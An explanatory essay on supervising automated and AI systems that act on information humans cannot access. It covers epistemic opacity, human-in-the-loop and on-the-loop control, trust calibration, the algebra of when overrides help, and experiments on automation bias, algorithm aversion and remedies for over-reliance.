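# Supervising AI systems that act on knowledge humans cannot reach, and how trust in them is built and calibrated

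## What it means to delegate to a system that knows more than its supervisor

In supervised autonomy, a machine acts by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches it, answers for its actions and can stop, correct or limit it. Examples include autopilots, some weapons, large parts of a nuclear power station and a growing number of AI programs that carry out tasks for users. Supervision is fairly easy to picture when the supervisor could do the same job more slowly, but it is harder when the machine makes choices using information the supervisor does not have.

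The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a simple example. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts that the ship's automatic navigation failed, nobody on board intervened, and the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Officers cannot sense latitude directly, so they read the ship's position off an instrument and need a landmark, a depth sounding or a second instrument to find out that the reading is wrong. The crew could have taken over at any time, but they had no reason to unless they already doubted the position.

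Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, traces delegation within organisations to limits of attention, expertise and access to information, and describes it as a trade of control for expertise. The person delegating benefits from what a better-informed agent knows but loses some ability to direct the work. How bad that trade is depends a good deal on why the information is out of reach.

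### Four ways information can be out of reach

Inaccessible information is information a system uses that its supervisor cannot sense, cannot interpret, or cannot process at the speed or volume the task demands.

Sometimes a system knows more than its supervisor because it has a sensor that people lack. People cannot sense radar echoes, so a driver whose car brakes in response to one cannot check the signal directly. Yet cars with radar can brake much more effectively than a human, according to *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014). Science has depended on devices that extend the senses for decades. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) mentions radio telescopes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose output other instruments must process before a person can look at it.

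A supervisor may have too little time to act even when every reading is on display. Cummings puts the lag between nerve and muscle at about half a second in all humans, while an aircraft's computer can detect and correct instability in microseconds. The computer has therefore made the correction before a pilot can notice the disturbance and approve a response.

A supervisor may also be unable to check a system's work because it has too many steps, even if no single step is hard. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked a property of more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart (2021) notes in *Opacity thought through* that no human could do this in a reasonable time. Supervisors' attention is also limited. Cummings points to vigilance research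 in which people find it very difficult to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes, which is shorter than most shifts.

Finally, the information may be in a form that nobody can interpret. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and a person can print all of them without finding out why the network gives one answer rather than another. *Alien knowledge* (Weinberger, 2017) calls such models "often beyond human comprehension" and suggests that people may have to get used to knowing some things without understanding them.

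Missing sensors, too little time and too much data are practical limits on what people can follow. Engineers can turn a radar echo into a picture, replay a log at a thousandth of the speed, or split a long check among many people and a second computer. These remedies mostly come too late for the person on watch, but they let somebody establish afterwards whether the machine was right. A computation in a form people cannot interpret may be impossible to understand even in principle, because slowing it down or dividing it up only yields more of the same numbers. This remains an open question, because unreadable calculations are sometimes replaced by readable ones, and Humphreys allows that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations behind it.

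Most real systems combine several of these barriers. The braking car, for example, acts on an echo that the driver cannot sense, and it acts before the driver could have evaluated the echo even if they had sensed it.

### Opacity, and depending on experts

Humphreys calls the general condition epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, and concluded from them that in a growing number of sciences the best epistemic authority is no longer human, and that people have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

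The word "essentially" in "essentially opaque" is slightly misleading. It refers to what humans can do given the way they are, so it covers computations that are merely too fast or too long for them. A process can be essentially opaque in this sense and still be open to a team with good tools and plenty of time. Beisbart objects that nobody knows what an "epistemically relevant element" is. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate in a given year, a scientist can inspect every one of them and the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. One repair, which Beisbart credits to Durán and Formanek, is to call a computation opaque when no human can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds even this too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know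 and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits supervision best, because a supervisor seldom needs to know every step but can't tell a good surprise from a bad one without some idea of why the machine chose as it did.

None of this makes dependence irrational. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to depend on an expert whose evidence one cannot assess. He starts from things he believes without possessing the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs. But as Almassi (2007) summarises the point in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do this for more than a few. Scientists routinely depend on other scientists in the same way, so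 such dependence is not a weakness peculiar to laypeople.

Hardwig describes the layperson as believing without evidence, but many philosophers now hold that a reliable expert's word is itself indirect evidence. If a machine's output likewise counts as evidence only because the machine is reliable, its supervisor needs grounds for thinking it reliable, and those grounds must come from somewhere other than the information the supervisor cannot read.

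Lee and See observe that people trust engineers less for their individual ability than for the education and regulation behind the profession. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, suggests that certification by a regulator could support trust in robots in the same way. The analogy is limited because an engineer can explain a calculation to a colleague with the same training, and no human has been trained as a neural network has. Still, the debate about simulations has largely favored Hardwig's view. Beisbart reports that few philosophers deny that simulations are opaque, and that several argue they produce knowledge anyway.

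### Approving each action, or watching with the power to stop it

The usual scale for how much a person has handed over to a machine goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Cummings gives the ten levels in their later form, which comes to this:

| Level | What the computer does |
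|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists every option |
| 3 | Lists a short selection |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the person |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report |
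| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The important step for supervision is from level 5, where nothing happens until the supervisor agrees, to level 6, where the action goes ahead unless the supervisor objects in time. Engineers distinguish between a human *in* the loop and a human *on* the loop. In Nahavandi's account, a machine with a human in the loop works for a while, then stops and waits for a command. A machine with a human on the loop can finish the task by itself, while a supervisor watches and can veto or stop it. Nahavandi's example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that, once active, finds, evaluates and engages incoming missiles without help, but has an abort button for the supervisor. Both arrangements are called human oversight, and European law now attaches duties to that term.

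An inattentive supervisor slows a system that must wait for approval (in the loop) but leaves a system that acts unless stopped (on the loop) without a safeguard. Although requiring approval therefore seems safer, there is often no time for it, since nobody can consider each shot against a missile that is seconds away. Designers of fast systems sometimes set an authority rule in advance to determine whose choice prevails when person and machine disagree.

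Critics object that the scale deals almost entirely with who makes the final decision and barely covers how the human and the machine might work together. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist of automation, and his colleagues later made the scale more flexible by applying its ten levels separately to taking in information, analysing it, deciding and acting. This matters a great deal when the supervisor cannot reach the information, because a machine may need approval for every action, at level 5, and yet have collected and filtered everything on the supervisor's screen at level 9 or 10. The supervisor is then agreeing with a choice based on the evidence that the machine selected for it.

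Machines can also lack relevant information. Cummings writes that a route planner finds the best path based on the data it has, which may not include an accident or a storm ahead. She generally advises automating where uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Elsewhere, a human supervisor can contribute because they may know something the machine does not.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

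Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See distinguish the two because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An overworked operator may also rely on a machine that he or she does not much trust.

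*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the conditions of its use, and trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. Over-trust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and under-trust is less. Over-trust may lead to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and under-trust may lead to disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each: pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take control as it flew an Airbus A320 into the ground, and some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Experimenters have since studied two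 related tendencies, called automation bias and algorithm aversion.

Trust can be right on average and still fit a system's capability poorly. Lee and See add that trust needs *resolution*, so that a large change in capability produces a similarly large change in trust, and *specificity*, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A pilot may be right to trust an autopilot in cruise but wrong to trust it when its sensors are iced over, so a single level of trust in the autopilot cannot suit both conditions.

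Lee and See say that trust in automation can rest on its performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). These support one another, since people infer the process from the performance and the purpose from the process. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of them and fragile when it rests on only one. Inaccessible information makes the process harder to follow. A supervisor who cannot follow it has to rely on past performance and the designer's account of the purpose, and is unlikely to notice when a system is getting good results for reasons that will not last.

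*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) measures calibration as the gap *H* − *M*, where *H* estimates the human's trust and *M* estimates the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. Given a tolerance τ, the user is well calibrated when the gap is between −τ and τ, over-trusts the system when it is above τ, and under-trusts it when it is below −τ. Higher stakes call for a smaller tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a user at 0.9 over-trusts a system at 0.7, because the gap is 0.2.

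The two estimates are the weak point. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that computes the gap during a conversation. *H* depended mostly on whether users accepted the output, with an effective weight of about 0.85, and otherwise on how they rated it, so it largely measures reliance rather than trust. *M* started from a general benchmark score, which Ding and colleagues themselves criticise as having too little to do with the task, and then changed with an observer's judgements about events in the session. A gap of zero can therefore mean either good calibration or two errors of the same size. In fifteen sessions, the prototype detected shifts in both estimates, and the gap narrowed in all six cases of over-trust in which someone corrected the output. These results are encouraging, but the data are limited.

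Trust questionnaires measure how much people trust a system, not how reliable it is. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition and biometric payment. It argues for appropriate trust over maximum trust, and treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but complete trust in a system that never fails would not be a mistake.

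All of this assumes ground truth, a correct answer that someone knows independently of the system. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that researchers have applied calibration well beyond the problems where that assumption holds. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. By the usual test the hiker's trust was well placed, because the recommendation was correct, but length was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration makes sense for well-defined problems with a stable standard of success. For other problems their objection seems right, and it applies especially to systems whose supervisors cannot work out the correct answer even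 afterwards.

### When the power to override helps

An override is a supervisor's decision to replace or block a system's choice. Simple algebra shows that a system can be less safe with a supervisor who can override it than without one.

Let the system be right with probability *p*. The supervisor catches a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct choices. Suppose for now that all mistakes cost the same, that the supervisor puts every caught error right, and that overriding a correct choice produces a wrong one. Correct outcomes then come from correct choices that the supervisor leaves alone and from errors that the supervisor catches, so accuracy under supervision is

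*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The machine alone scores *p*. Supervision beats that only if the errors it repairs, (1 − *p*)*d*, outnumber the correct choices it spoils, *pf*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

If a system is right 95% of the time, and its supervisor catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct choices, supervision lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.25%. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors, of which the supervisor corrects 20, and 950 correct choices, of which the supervisor spoils 47.5 on average. To break even, the supervisor's rate of catching errors would have to be 19 times the rate of wrong overrides, and here it is only 8 times. If the supervisor still overrode 5% of correct choices, they would have to catch 95% of the errors.

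The supervisor in this example has real insight into the task. Someone who is eight times as likely to override an error as a correct choice would improve any machine with an accuracy below about 89%, but this machine is too accurate for their overrides to help. To improve a machine that is 99% accurate, a supervisor would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override an error as a correct choice, and at 99.9% accuracy, more than 999 times. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides have to be right, and in the example only about 30% are.

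Inaccessible information worsens the problem by bringing *d* and *f* closer together. A supervisor who knows nothing relevant beyond what the machine has already used, and cannot follow how the machine used it, overrides errors and correct choices at about the same rate. The ratio is then close to 1, so overriding helps only if the machine is wrong more often than right. Supervisors can avoid this by overriding mainly when they have information that the machine lacks, such as news of an accident on the planned route. Overriding a choice because it looks odd is much riskier, since a better-informed machine will often make correct choices that look odd.

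It is also generous to assume that the supervisor corrects every error they catch. If only half of the replacements are correct, the ratio *d*/*f* has to be twice as high, or 38 in the example.

Costs are rarely equal, though, and this is where the case for overrides recovers. Let an error that gets through cost *C*, and let a wrong override cost *c*. Supervision now pays when

*d*/*f* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*c*/*C*).

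If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold in the example drops from 19 to 1.9, and the supervisor's ratio of 8 is well above it. The 20 repaired errors prevent 200 units of harm, and the 47.5 spoiled choices cause 47.5. Accuracy still falls to 92.25%, but it is no longer the right measure. This supervisor breaks even when a missed error does about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong override. The same formula applies to a power to stop a machine. If stopping it merely wastes a few minutes and letting it run could kill someone, even a rather poor supervisor is worth having. With a defensive weapon, both kinds of mistake can do serious harm, because a wrongly aborted shot lets the missile through.

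Parasuraman and Riley describe the same base-rate problem in automated alarms. They write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and often arise because the trade-off between false alarms and misses was set without considering the base rate of the dangerous condition. If real emergencies are rare, even a good alarm is mostly wrong when it sounds. A supervisor's override is like an alarm about the machine. A better machine makes fewer errors that need overriding, so a larger share of the supervisor's overrides is likely to be mistaken.

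### How much a track record proves

Working out *p*, *d* and *f* requires a count of past cases, and a supervisor who cannot follow the system's process may have little to go on except its past results. If all of those results were successes, the strength of the evidence depends on how many there were, according to a rule doctors use to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen.

If a system's true failure rate is *q*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would get through all *n* trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,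 recommend the formula to surgeons for more than 30 cases. The textbook formula for confidence bounds breaks down when there are no failures, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the 3/*n* rule simple and very accurate for large *n*. At 100 trials it gives 3%, against an exact figure of 2.95%.

By this rule, a hundred flawless runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 34. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million times takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*. A clean record therefore usually proves much less about rare disasters than people who have lived with the system for years tend to feel it does.

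A clean record is also evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed the failures. This is a particular problem when the system uses information its supervisor cannot reach, because a supervisor who cannot tell right choices from wrong ones will record both as successes. The Royal Majesty's navigation log would have shown no failures for most of those 24 hours. If observers detect only one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no observed failures rises from 3/*n* to 15/*n*.

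The trials must also be independent, a condition people easily overlook. A thousand runs on near-copies of the same case provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, and a software update may reset the count to zero. Future cases also have to resemble past ones. Cummings notes that radar braking is less reliable in rain and on standing water. Three thousand runs without a failure on dry roads put an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the failure rate there, but leave the rate in rain unknown.

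## Experiments on when people follow or reject machine advice

A supervisor improves a machine's decisions only if they catch enough of its errors (at rate *d*) to make up for the correct choices they wrongly override (at rate *f*). Both rates are hard to measure at work because nobody can tell at the time which of the machine's choices are wrong. Experimenters know which are wrong because they plant the errors. Psychologists have run such experiments for about thirty years, with results that seem contradictory. People follow machines that are plainly wrong, but they also abandon machines that outperform them. Much depends on what they have already seen of the machine and what they would use instead.

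### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid was not completely reliable but that the map and gauges were always right.

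Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The first six tested for errors of omission, in which people miss something because the aid did not announce it. The other six tested for errors of commission, in which people follow the aid against other evidence. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the gauge or map that contradicted it was on the same screen.

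Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. The same pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

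The students relied on their aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it was about 82% reliable, but it announced 94% of events and gave correct instructions 94% of the time. Their over-reliance is therefore hard to attribute to blind faith in computers. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

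Students with the aid did perform better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid alone was right on 88, so human supervision added about two-thirds of a correct response per 100 events. Students responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events the aid got wrong, but failed to respond properly to 4.97 of the 88 it got right. That makes *d* 47% and *f* 5.6%, a ratio of 8.3, while supervising a machine that is right 88% of the time requires a ratio of 7.3 to break even. Many of the failures on those 88 events were probably slips by people busy with a joystick rather than deliberate overrides, but both lower the score equally.

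### Wrong advice and the end of "I don't know"

Skitka's students could have found the right response by looking at another part of the screen. A supervisor who lacks the relevant information often has no such check, and the sensible response may be to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time.

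In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone requesting it. The share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%, the share they got right fell from 27% to 7%, and the share they got wrong rose from 38% to 92%. Across the conditions without money at stake, accuracy was 9.2% with AI and 27.5% without it. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

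Confidence, by contrast, rose with AI. In the one experiment that measured it, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, average confidence still nearly doubled, from 37.7 without AI to 73.5 with it.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often, and in the last experiment payment raised accuracy with AI from 7% to 14%. Participants with AI still declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for those without it. At ten cents a question, participants with AI advice lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while those without it lost less than one cent.

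Participants who followed the model's advice may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that nobody who follows usually wrong advice can be. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model, and more advanced models were frequently right on all but one of them. Somebody whose usual chatbot answers such questions well has a fair reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know". The experiments do show how badly this habit works when the advice is usually wrong, at least for film trivia. Researchers don't yet know whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

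### The same mark from a teacher or from an AI

Another way to study deference is to keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either a person or an AI. Silicon Canals reports that the sample was 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and describes one exercise in which four of the five parts had ticks, making it worth eight points, but the mark was five. The screen showed everything a teacher needed to correct the mark.

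The experiment measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's revised mark and the right one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI had given it, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. Who teachers thought had given the mark made no significant difference when it was too generous.

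If the teachers had deferred to AI in general, they would have accepted its lenient mistakes as well as its harsh ones. Perhaps they took a harsh mark as strictness when it came from a machine and as a mistake when it came from a colleague, though this is a guess. Dolan reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that the teachers said they distrusted AI. Like Skitka's students, they relied on a machine more than their stated opinion of it would suggest.

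### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, documented the opposite mistake. In three of their five studies, participants played a business school admissions officer and used application data to predict how real students had ranked in their class, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In the other two studies, participants ranked American states by the number of departing air passengers. Participants then had to choose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human forecasts were their own in four studies and another participant's in one.

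Before choosing, each participant had seen the results of the model's forecasts, a human's forecasts, both or neither. The model was the better choice for all of them, as human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the air passenger task. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model did better for 610 of them. As a group, these 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model.

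Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first study, its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which is unimpressive for a model the researchers had described as sophisticated, but the human forecasts were off by nearly 27. People who saw the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 out of 5, against 3.0 for people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Their trust in the model may well have become more accurate, but their choice depended on comparing the model with the human, and they had revised only their view of the model. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

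Machines may not gain much trust from their successes either. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who sometimes made a mistake that an AI then corrected. The mistake reduced trust in the adviser, but the correction did not increase trust in the AI. In this study people did hold errors against a human, perhaps because the adviser was supposed to be an expert. The study is fairly small, so it could have missed a modest gain in trust in the AI.

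### A little control restores use

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people adjust the model's forecasts in a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

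In an online experiment with 816 people, participants chose a model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. On average, they used only part of the allowance. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.33.

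Forecasts became more accurate because more people used the model. The adjustments themselves contributed little, since, as Dietvorst and colleagues note, people who adjust algorithmic forecasts often make them worse. In the air passenger task, where people could change 10 forecasts as much as they liked, 77% chose the model, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not change any. A tight limit on each adjustment keeps both wrong and useful overrides small, and losing the useful ones would matter more if the model occasionally failed badly. A little control would presumably have attracted people to a bad model too, so this method suits organizations that already have good evidence that their model forecasts better than their staff.

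### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people usually give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure was the

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph and then read that the answer was 163 pounds. Half of them believed that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. (Both were true, since it was the average of 415 people's guesses.) The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, so someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to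 152 in one case and 149 in the other.

The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move further toward the advice. The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5 for advice from one randomly chosen person, and an average of hundreds of guesses deserves more. Logg and colleagues call the preference for algorithmic advice algorithm appreciation, but in this case people still trusted the algorithm too little, though more than they trusted other people. They found the same preference in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Other researchers they asked to predict the results expected people to prefer human advice.

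The findings on aversion and appreciation are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Participants in the photograph experiment had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier aversion studies, too, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. Logg's participants also weighed an algorithm's advice against other people's advice, whereas most of Dietvorst's chose between a model and their own judgment, which people generally favor over anyone's advice. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues offered that same choice. Experienced forecasters also relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

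A supervisor with long experience and a strong opinion, who sees the machine make an occasional mistake, is therefore likely to show algorithm aversion. A busy supervisor with no opinion and little feedback is more likely to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. People who cannot access the machine's information tend to be in the second position, because they lack both grounds for an opinion and a way to notice mistakes. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it fits what they found.

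### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

If people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, a person with an AI would do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination still did better than people alone, so an evaluation that only compares staff with and without an AI can show a clear benefit even when the AI would have done better alone.

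Combinations of people and AI tended to outperform either alone when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. The algebra of overrides also suggests this, since a more accurate machine requires a more discerning supervisor. Combining people and AI lowered performance in tasks that required a decision, but did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

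The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used AI systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, better systems have increased the number of tasks in which a person's involvement lowers accuracy. The pattern is less informative about rare, serious errors, for which average accuracy is the wrong measure.

### Remedies that improve judgment and remedies that shift reliance

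Designers have tried many ways to get people to rely on AI more appropriately. Some could make people better at telling good advice from bad, while others only change how much of it they follow. Better discrimination widens the gap between *d*, the share of wrong advice that people reject, and *f*, the share of correct advice that they reject. Greater compliance alone lowers both. On a question with two possible answers, if both fall by δ, people's accuracy changes by δ(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the machine's own accuracy. Greater compliance therefore raises accuracy if the machine is right more than half the time and lowers it if the machine is right less than half the time, although people are no better at judging the advice.

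Explaining an AI's advice often just makes people more compliant. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), gave people an AI about as accurate as they were and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Later experiments have not been much more encouraging. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), write that explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions. This may be because a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation.

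Displayed uncertainty ought to do better, because it is supposed to show people where the errors are. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. These are the estimated rates at which they agreed with the AI:

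| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading raised agreement by nearly six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so it increased reliance without changing discrimination. With *p* at one half, such a shift cannot change accuracy, and accuracy did not change significantly in any group. The single score appears to have narrowed the gap, but the differences between the gaps were not statistically significant.

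People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked on the links in the AI's answer less often (32% of the time, against 56% without uncertainty information) and searched the web less (25% against 34%). They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. This is safe only if the scores are reliable, but they came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The display might work better with more accurate scores.

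There is only weak evidence that telling people about an AI's limitations helps them calibrate their trust in it. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the result. One group learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the assessment a lot. Of the introductions tested, only this one affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures of performance. Which 15 cases people saw made far more difference. Participants only rated their trust and never acted on the advice, so the study cannot show whether the warning would have changed how much they relied on it.

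Warnings about people's own errors may be more useful. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka trained some students about errors of omission and commission. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. None of these measures, including the training, reduced errors of omission. The gain from training is encouraging, but we can't say that students got better at telling wrong instructions from correct ones without knowing whether they still followed the correct ones as often. The same caution applies to the payments that improved accuracy on the film questions, because nearly all the advice there was wrong and people could do better simply by using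 less of it.

Making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion is probably the most promising of these remedies for people who have some knowledge of their own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this design on 199 people, along with two others that made people wait for the suggestion or click to see it. They call all three cognitive forcing, because the designs push people to think before accepting an answer. People over-relied on the AI less than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Ventura and colleagues add that committing to an answer first can improve the joint performance of person and AI, which suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from people getting better at telling good advice from bad.

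Answering first can keep people from making full use of good advice. Logg's participants all answered first, and they then moved less than halfway toward advice that was almost exactly right. Answering first also does little for people who have no basis for an answer. A driver cannot independently estimate a radar echo, and asking for an estimate would only produce a guess that the driver might then defend.

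### Scoring reliance requires a known answer

Nearly all of these results depend on the researchers knowing the correct answer. Skitka could count errors of commission because the gauges were always right. The students had already graduated, so Dietvorst could show that people chose the worse forecaster. The film questions and the weight of the person in the photograph also had known answers, and even the teachers' marks had a correct value given by simple arithmetic.

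Participants often don't find out which assessments were wrong, so they have little basis for calibrating their trust. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 skin lesions, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Most people who supervise systems that use information they can't access themselves are in much the same position as these participants.

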